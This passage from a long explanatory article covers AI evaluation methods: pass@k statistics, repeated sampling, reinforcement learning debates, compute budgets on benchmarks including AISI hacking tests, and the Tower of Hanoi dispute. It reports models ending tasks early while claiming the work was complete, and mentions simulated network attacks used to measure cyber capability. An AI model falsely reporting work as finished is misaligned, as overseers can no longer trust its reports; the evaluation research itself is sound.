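The third check exposes a weakness in Wu and colleagues' argument that such failures are a matter of "elicitation, not competence". They told models to check first whether a task's tools, materials and conditions met its basic requirements. The share of responses in which the model recognized an impossible task and declined to plan it rose from 26% to 57% for GLM-5.1 and from 13% to 43% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The instruction didn't identify what was wrong with any particular task, and it helped across a set of 1,145. But every task was impossible, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect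 score. To rule out indiscriminate rejection, the researchers would need to pair each task with a possible one, for example by replacing the slotted spoon with a ladle.

Wu and colleagues also went back to failed tasks and either told four models that the question contained an impossible premise or asked them about that premise on its own. The models then responded correctly in at least 90% of cases. However, the researchers did this only for tasks where the model's first reply had recognized the problem but gone along with the request anyway, so it's not surprising that the models had the relevant knowledge. For DeepSeek R1, this excluded the 60% of replies that had never raised the problem, which are the ones most likely to reflect a missing ability.

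A prompt can pass all three checks and still do part of the task for the model. STAR doesn't mention cars, but it tells the model to state what it needs to accomplish. A critic could say that knowing when to do this without a reminder, as an adult does, is a large part of common sense. Someone who separates competence from performance could answer that a general reminder doesn't solve any particular problem, so the model must be doing the rest itself. Both are partly right, because answering when told to state the goal and answering without that instruction are different abilities.

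## What repeated sampling shows

A model's replies to the same prompt can vary, so careful testers run the prompt many times and count the successes. The same count can give very different scores, depending on whether the tester reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed.

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

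pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A tester doesn't know *p*, only that *c* out of *n* tries succeeded. The usual estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries out of *n*. The first formula finds the share of groups of *k* tries that contain at least one success, and the second finds the share that contain only successes.

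Suppose a model gets a question right in 6 out of 10 tries. There are 120 ways to choose three of those tries. Four of these groups contain only failures, so pass@3, the estimated chance of at least one success in three tries, is 116/120, or about 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3, the estimated chance that all three tries succeed, is 20/120, or about 17%. From the same ten replies, an admirer can say that the model nearly always solves the problem within three tries, and a critic can say that it usually fails at least once in three.

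We could also put 0.6 into the first pair of formulas, which gives 94% and 22%. But on average that method underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k, while the counting method does neither. Both methods are imprecise when the sample is small. After 6 successes in 10 tries, the 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from 26% to 88%, so the interval for pass^3 runs from 2% to 68%.

### What failures rule out

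A model that succeeds 60% of the time fails a single try 40% of the time, so one failure is very weak evidence about whether a model usually succeeds. Ten failures in a row are much stronger evidence, because such a model would fail all ten tries only about once in 10,000 sets of ten.

When every try fails, we can calculate an upper limit on the success rate. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which *n* failures in a row would have a 5% chance of happening:

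(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten tries, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 26%. If it fails all 100 tries, the limit is about 3%. (For large *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*.) Ten failures are therefore enough to reject the claim that the model usually succeeds, but not the claim that it succeeds one time in five, because a model with that success rate would fail all ten tries about 11% of the time.

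The limit applies only to the setup tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 20 times in Jo's test without a system prompt, which puts its success rate under those conditions below about 14%. The same model usually succeeded with the STAR prompt.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If a tester asks again in the same chat, the model's earlier answers are part of its input and may influence the next one. At temperature 0, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so a tester learns little more from a hundred tries than from one.

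Repeated failures lower the upper limit on a model's chance of solving a question, but no finite number of failures brings that limit to zero. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about whole tests, where the share of questions that a model fails to solve in *k* tries is only an upper limit on the share that it would never solve.

### Many tries on one question

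A hundred tries on one question give a good estimate of the model's success rate on that question, but they may be almost no help in predicting its success rate on other questions that seem to need the same ability.

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of all errand questions and 10% of the time on the other half, so its overall rate is 50%. A tester who picks one question and asks it 100 times will get a result near 90% or near 10%, and either is badly wrong as an estimate of the overall rate. A tester who asks 100 different questions once each will usually get within a few points of 50%. In general, with *m* questions and *r* tries on each, the variance of the estimate is

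*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mr*)

where *B* is the variance of the success rates between questions and *W* is the average variance of a single try on a given question. More tries shrink only the second term. Here *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.09, so the first tester's estimate has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points and the second tester's has one of 5, although both ran 100 tries.

Real models do tend to be nearly all-or-nothing on a given question. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times on each question from 16 benchmarks. GPT-5-mini was the most consistent. Its success rate on a question was, on average, only about 5 percentage points away from either 0% or 100%. Even for the least consistent model, GLM-4.6, the average distance was 12 points. (Ten runs per question make models look slightly more consistent than they are.)

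How much a model gains from extra tries depends on whether it could fail any question or always fails the same ones. A model with a 50% chance on every question will solve about 99.9% of them at least once in ten tries. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the others will still have solved only 50% after ten tries. Both models would score about 50% on a single run of the test.

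### Lucky successes

Giving a model credit for any success in *k* tries avoids many false negatives, but it rewards guessing. On a question with two options, such as walking or driving, random guessing gets at least one of ten tries right 99.9% of the time. With four options, the figure is 94%. A tester who reports pass@10 should therefore compare it with a guesser's score in ten tries, not in one.

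Pass^k is much harder to achieve by coin flips, since ten flips would all give the right answer only about once in 1,000 tests. But a model that always recommends driving would get a perfect pass^10 on the car wash question, so we would still need a paired test.

Another solution is to use questions whose answers are hard to guess. Even a question with many possible answers may be guessed correctly if there are enough tries. The answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer at least once. A long proof or a computer program that has to pass many tests is far harder to produce by luck.

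Even a success that isn't luck may be useless if nobody can find it. A programmer can run tests on 100 versions of a program and keep one that works. Someone who gets 100 conflicting answers to a medical question usually can't tell which is right. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* measures how well a selector, meaning any method of choosing between answers, solves this problem:

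recovery = (score with the selector − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

If a model scores 30% on one try, its pass@k is 80%, and a selector raises its score to 45%, the selector has recovered 15 of the 50 available points, or 30%. The other 35 points come from problems where the model produced a correct answer but the selector didn't choose it.

### Ten thousand tries

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated sampling could improve the results of the models of that time. They generated up to 10,000 answers to each mathematics and programming problem, but at most 250 for each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs.

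A single try missed much of what the models could do. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one try and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one try. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. In many cases, each tenfold increase in tries added about the same number of percentage points.

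Choosing the correct answer was much harder in mathematics, where no program could check the reasoning. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of problems called MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 tries to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose an answer by taking the most common one or by using another model to score them. The best of these methods chose correctly on 40.5% of problems with 100 tries and only 41.4% with 10,000. Taking the most common answer fails when the correct one is rare, however many tries the model gets.

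Some of the successes may have been luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one try and 57% with 10,000. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing an answer on each try, it has a 63% chance of guessing it at least once in 10,000 tries, and the answers in this set are often short numbers, which are easier to guess. The researchers checked for luck with a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They read 105 solutions in which it had reached the right answer to a grade-school problem, and found valid reasoning in 96. But this is little evidence about Pythia-160M, a much weaker model working on harder problems.

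Two cases of total failure had different explanations. All eight Pythia models failed every competitive programming problem in 10,000 tries per problem, possibly because they had trained on less code than the other models. Each model's success rate on any one problem is therefore probably below 0.03%. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every grade-school problem except one, which it failed 10,000 times because the official answer was wrong. Reading the problem revealed this error, which more sampling could not have done.

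Tests for code can be faulty too. Brown and colleagues ran solutions known to be correct through the tests for 122 programming problems, and the tests for 35 of them failed at least one correct solution. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the bugs had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, so a bad fix might pass by chance. The overall results were similar with those bugs left out.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

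Developers train many reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and the training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. The model before this training is called the base model. If the training only makes the base model's rare successes common, many of the base model's failures were arguably false negatives. If the training adds new abilities, those failures were true signs that the base model lacked them.

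In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. The researchers concluded that the training made models more likely to use reasoning they already had, and reduced the range of problems they could solve.

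Training can raise a model's score with one try while lowering its score with ten. Suppose strategy A solves 70 problems out of 100, strategy B solves the other 30, and the base model picks each strategy half the time. It has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each try, so it scores 50% with one try and 99.9% with ten. If training makes it choose A 90% of the time, its score with one try rises to 66%, but its chance of solving each of the 30 problems that need B falls to 10% per try. With ten tries, it now scores about 90%, compared with the base model's 99.9%.

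Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems to check whether the base models were guessing. Among 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing probably doesn't explain the programming results either, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Yue and colleagues have weaker evidence that the base model could produce the trained model's solutions, because part of it comes from only two AIME problems.

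They also found that a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model did better than its base model at every number of tries. So training can raise pass@k, and the lack of a rise in the other models needs an explanation.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that lucky answers explained Yue and colleagues' result. They counted a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, even at 1,024 tries. This is a serious challenge to Yue and colleagues, because AIME answers are easy enough to guess in that many tries. But the trained model had no clear advantage on two easier sets of problems and none on a third that included a lot of physics. The reasoning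 was judged by a small AI model, which could have made errors, although the researchers ran it several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

Other researchers looked for problems that the base model couldn't solve at all. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles based on a Flash game about sorting robots. A small model from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help, because the model never produced one. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

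The base model solved none of these puzzles in 12,800 tries, so its average success rate on them was probably below about 0.02%. If the training only made existing successes more common, it made them more than 4,000 times as common, which is hard to explain as merely a gain in reliability. But the result comes from a small model trained on hundreds of puzzles of the same type, and in related tests models still struggled with problems that needed a really different approach.

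Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number of problems became unsolvable later. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Some of the newly solved problems may already have been solvable, since a model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem would fail 256 tries in a row 28% of the time. Still, a fall in total pass@k doesn't prove that a model learned nothing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends also reporting which problems the model can no longer solve, because a higher pass@1 can hide these losses.

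Whether reinforcement learning adds anything seems to depend on how close the base model already is to solving the problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built tiny models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models first learned from arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved pass@1 on such problems but not pass@128. It improved pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points when the training used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. The researchers required every step to be correct, so guessing can't explain the gain.

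A model also seems to need some starting point. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five small problems if it had already seen chains of two. A model that could solve the small problems but had never seen a chain didn't improve.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how more reliable steps can lead to new successes. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it will complete about 1% of its attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 99%, it will complete about 82%. Whether the training created a new ability or only improved existing ones can depend on whether one judges the whole problem or the steps.

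*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any training step that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of solving some problem. The two-strategy example above is a simple case. The proof explains why a trained model might become less likely to solve some problems, but it doesn't settle the dispute. It assumes that the model has a fixed list of strategies and that training can only change how often the model uses each one, so it can't show that real training never creates a strategy.

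Researchers were still publishing evidence for the original view in November 2026. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Most of the experiments on both sides used small open models, so they don't show how much leading companies' far larger training runs add.

### Choosing the best of 21 models

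Fowler and colleagues asked how much better their 21 models could do as a group than the best one could do alone. Choosing the best model for each question would remove, on average, 54% of the errors made by the top single model on each benchmark. Getting one answer from every model and choosing a correct one whenever there was one would remove 66% of the errors, and getting ten answers from each would remove 82%.

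The paper's subtitle says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, which is misleading because the 82% is a share of errors, averaged over the benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by about 13 points, from 82.4% to 95.2%. By the researchers' figures, generating all those answers cost about 55 times as much as using the top model once.

One part of their method corrects for mistaking luck for ability, which is easy to do with repeated tests. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and we run each one ten times. The luckiest will typically get about eight right. If we choose that model and report its success rate as 80%, we overstate its ability, and it will probably get about five right in its next ten runs.

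Fowler and colleagues estimated how fast this inflation shrinks as the number of runs grows, and used the trend to work out the score with unlimited runs. Ten runs are few for this purpose, so they checked the results with a statistical model of each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability in each topic. Uncorrected accuracy was too high by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the correction lowered the score from 53.6% to 49.1%. The 54% figure includes this correction.

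The 66% and 82% figures have a different problem, which is that they assume a judge that recognizes every correct answer and costs nothing, as the researchers acknowledge. With ten runs from each of the 21 models, a perfect judge needs only one correct answer out of 210. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, normally offers four options, so even 21 random guesses would include a correct answer 99.8% of the time. The models' score of 100% under a perfect judge is therefore almost no evidence of what they know.

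The programming results are more informative, because working code is hard to guess and tests can partly check whether it is correct. On BigCodeBench, the top model's accuracy was 35.8%, compared with 77.5% for all 210 answers from a group of 21 models. However, one model's failure isn't a false negative just because another model got the question right.

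## Failures caused by too small a compute budget

Repeated sampling gives a model more tries, but a tester can also let it do more work within each try. Testers usually measure this work, or compute, in tokens. When a model fails with a small budget, it may be unable to do the task, or it may have run out of tokens before finishing.

### Why writing more can help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. If the model answers in a single token, all the calculation has to fit into one pass through those layers. Each token of working it writes before answering gives it another pass, and it can read the results of earlier passes in its own text.

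Suppose five cups cover five different objects, and someone swaps two cups at a time. Each step is easy for a model that writes out the new arrangement after every swap. But if the model has to name the final arrangement immediately, it must combine all the swaps within its layers, and a long enough list of swaps will exceed what those layers can compute.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add. Earlier research had shown that transformers that answer immediately can't solve some step-by-step problems once the input is long enough, assuming that certain standard but unproved conjectures are true. Tracking the cups is one such problem. For an input of *n* tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

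- about log *n* written steps add little (for 1,000 tokens of input, that would be around ten steps)
- about *n* steps are enough to track anything with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups
- a number of steps that grows like *n*², *n*³ or some other fixed power of *n* is enough for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in that way, and for no others.

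Written steps could also help by adding useful information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) cites a finding that even worked examples with incorrect steps can help.

These theorems describe idealized transformers with the best possible settings. A trained model may never have learned the right steps, so more tokens might not help. The theorems are also about inputs of unlimited length, so they don't show that a short question like the car wash one needs written working.

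If a model fails a problem when it can't write out its working, whether that failure is a false negative depends on which ability we mean to test. Suppose someone can multiply 347 by 86 on paper but not in their head. Their failure to do it mentally is a false negative if we're testing whether they can multiply, but not if we're testing whether they can do that multiplication mentally.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

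*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much real models improve with larger budgets. The main experiment used three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, which covered everything the model read and wrote. The paper also reused earlier results from two hacking tests, in which other models had up to 50 or 100 million tokens.

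A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older parts with a summary that the model wrote. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the software ended the run if the model kept submitting equivalent ones. After each answer, the software prompted the model to refine it or try a different approach. The software also told the model whether the answer was right in one condition, and only that it had saved the answer in the other. Each model had five runs per task in each condition.

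We can use these runs to draw what AISI calls a capability curve, which shows the success rate at every budget up to the cap. Suppose a model attempts a task five times, succeeding after 0.8, 3 and 12 million tokens in three runs and never succeeding in the other two. Its success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 20 million. A test capped at 1 million tokens would show only the 20% success rate.

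The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the usual level in published tests to the researchers' cap. Where published budgets vary, the largest is treated as the usual budget. The last column divides each gain by log₁₀(cap / usual budget) to put the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
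|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 very hard mathematics problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (86 tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (100 hard health conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

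TerminalBench's gain looks small because the budget rose by only 37%. The published tests for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro already allow a lot of compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath gain is imprecise because the test had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems.

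McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's score as having leveled off if, at the token cap, it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, all six models leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at the cap, as were all ten models on a set of 71 short hacking tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving. Results were mixed on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, although no model leveled off on Humanity's Last Exam before 64,000 tokens.

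The other hacking test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Results for two of the five models tested leveled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

Newer models generally scored higher than older ones with large compute budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Two models that score similarly with a small budget can therefore score quite differently with a large one.

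### One long run or several short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can use them all on one run (serial compute) or split them between ten runs of 1 million each (parallel compute). If a task needs 3 million tokens of successive steps, all ten short runs will fail. But if the right approach solves the task within 1 million tokens, and the model picks that approach 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten runs will succeed.

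McFadyen and colleagues reanalyzed their runs to compare the two methods at the same total cost. In the ten-run column, a task counts as solved if at least one run succeeds, as with pass@10.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
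| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On HealthBench, a run counts as a success if it scores above the median, so part of the gain may come from models that score near the median and exceed it in some runs. On the last three benchmarks, where models use tools and build on earlier work, splitting a smaller budget across several runs would have lowered the score. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

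Runs can share information. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let copies of a model share notes in a common folder while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A team of *k* copies did as well as 4*k* separate ones. Separate copies may do better when compute is scarce or when there is no clear way to measure progress. A model that fails both one long run and ten short ones may therefore succeed with some other way of using the same number of tokens.

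### Why the longest tasks fail first

AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its hacking tasks. It then calculates a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The institute keeps this low cap so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. AISI reports that its estimate of the best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when it raised the budget to 50 million tokens. The trend also became about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. For example, if a horizon doubled every five months at the small budget, it would double about every three months on a trend 60% steeper. A small budget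 can make each model look weaker and progress look slower.

The 14-hour figure is a rough extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on those.

Time horizons depend on the budget because longer tasks usually need more tokens. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a person would need. Token count grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

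Suppose an hour-long task takes a model 3 million tokens. By this rule, a ten-minute task takes between about 0.5 and 0.9 million. With a cap of 2.5 million, the model finishes the short task but not the long one. A tester who saw this pattern across many tasks might conclude that the model can't plan far ahead, even though the cap alone would produce the same pattern.

The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million-token cap, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, but not the sixth. It solved that task on every attempt without the cap, so its failures under the cap were false negatives.

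The rule has exceptions. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of those tasks every time under the same cap, so a very capable model doesn't always need many tokens for a long task. The rule is also based only on tasks that at least one model solved, since an unsolved task has no successful run to count.

### Rising and flat curves

If a model's score is still rising at the token cap, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens, and a failure at the cap is only weak evidence that it can't do the task. If the score has leveled off, extra tokens have stopped helping in this setup, either because the model has reached a real limit or because something else in the setup is holding it back.

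A model may fail a test because it ended its work early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 665 runs of seven models on research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the model ended the work itself, typically after using about a third of its time. It nearly always said the work was complete, but similar runs that continued gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline. The paper calculates that early endings caused 28% of the late flattening of the average score curve. Restarting a run when the model quit added 4.4 points within the same time limit.

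The computer a model works on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changing only the machine's resources can shift coding scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models. Missing information can also cause failures. Akata (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested coding agents on four scientific tasks and found that more time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model. The agent's knowledge of the task affected its results more than the time limit or the size of the model did.

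In the runs where McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers were right, 39% of the failures on TerminalBench had reached the token cap, compared with 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 1% or less on the other two benchmarks. Most of the failures that did not reach the cap ended because the model was repeating its answer. A larger cap alone would not have made those runs succeed, though a prompt that led the model to a new idea might have.

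The compute budget at which an old model stops improving is also a poor guide for testing a new one. Evidence in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) suggests that early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving at about the largest amount of compute they had used per task in training. Some recent models keep improving well beyond that amount, at least in some fields. Testers who set a budget where older models leveled off may therefore be stopping newer ones while they are still improving.

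The lower end of a rising score curve can underestimate a model's ability if the whole curve comes from one run with a large token budget. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, points out that a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. Similarly, a model told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first million exploring, so its score at that point could be lower than if it had been told from the start that it had only 1 million.

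### Feedback, cost and tasks that don't benefit

Telling a model whether its answer is right gives it help that many users can't provide. If a question has only five plausible answers, a model that learns each time whether it was wrong can find the right one by elimination. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. (The researchers left out multiple-choice questions, which would have made elimination even easier.)

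The condition without feedback was generous too, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, while a user needs to know which answer to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

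Feedback is realistic for programming and hacking, where the results can be checked, but not for most medical questions. A medical score that depends on feedback therefore overstates how well the model would serve a patient.

High budgets also cost money, but often not much per run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens. A serious attacker could easily afford such runs, so a test for dangerous abilities should allow budgets this large. Testers spend more because they need many runs. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

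Each further gain of the same size also takes more tokens than the last. AISI found that every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 3 points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 13, and gaining another 13 would take a total budget of 1 billion tokens.

Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests, therefore suggests measuring the cost per success. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of runs at $2 each, 40% at $10 and 50% at $30. A success then costs $40, $25 and $60 on average, so the $10 budget is the cheapest per success. But the $30 budget reveals more of what the model can do, which is what matters if a single success would be dangerous.

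Testers may be able to save money by predicting the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens, whereas their full test could take up to 27 billion tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so cheap runs can't replace expensive ones when the concern is a new dangerous ability.

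Finally, more compute doesn't help on every task. AISI suggests that it helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and little when feedback is weak or absent. A large budget also doesn't make up for a weaker model. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests how well models design the physical layout of electronic circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task. The open model GLM-5.3 used three times as many tokens and scored 0.48.

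## Whether success with tools counts as the model's own

Unlike extra tokens, a tool does part of the model's work. For example, a model might miscount the words in a long paragraph, then write a two-line program that gets the right total. One view is that the first test did show that the model can't count, because the computer did the counting the second time. Another is that it didn't, because the model correctly specified what to count and how, and an accountant is no less skilled for using a spreadsheet.

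In 2025 researchers had this argument in public over a children's puzzle.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first and the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player first moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of

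2ⁿ − 1

moves. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767, but the rule for choosing the next move never gets any harder.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle to reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They also used three others: swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. They could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a program checked every move. The models had no tools and had to write out the complete list of moves. The researchers analyzed 25 answers at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

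Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed toward zero from about seven or eight. Near that point they also began writing less working, although most had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* presents the result as further evidence that reasoning models fail on problems unlike those they trained on.

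### Impossible crossings and long answers

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that some of the river crossings on which the models scored zero had no solution. Under the rules, a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across.

The objection was correct, and the Apple team dropped those puzzles from a revised version. They added that the models mostly failed from three pairs upward anyway, even though three pairs can cross in only 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable crossings only. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four, but had most trouble with five pairs and a boat that held three. A bigger boat allows many solutions,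 so the number of pairs is a poor guide to a crossing's difficulty.

Lawsen's second objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the limit. The models were therefore certain to fail at 15 disks, whatever their ability. (The Apple team has since removed towers of more than 12 disks.) But a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse there.

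Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. In one replication, a model ended its list early, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but stopping early would not produce the illegal moves found in Apple's test. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

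Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

### Small errors in a long list

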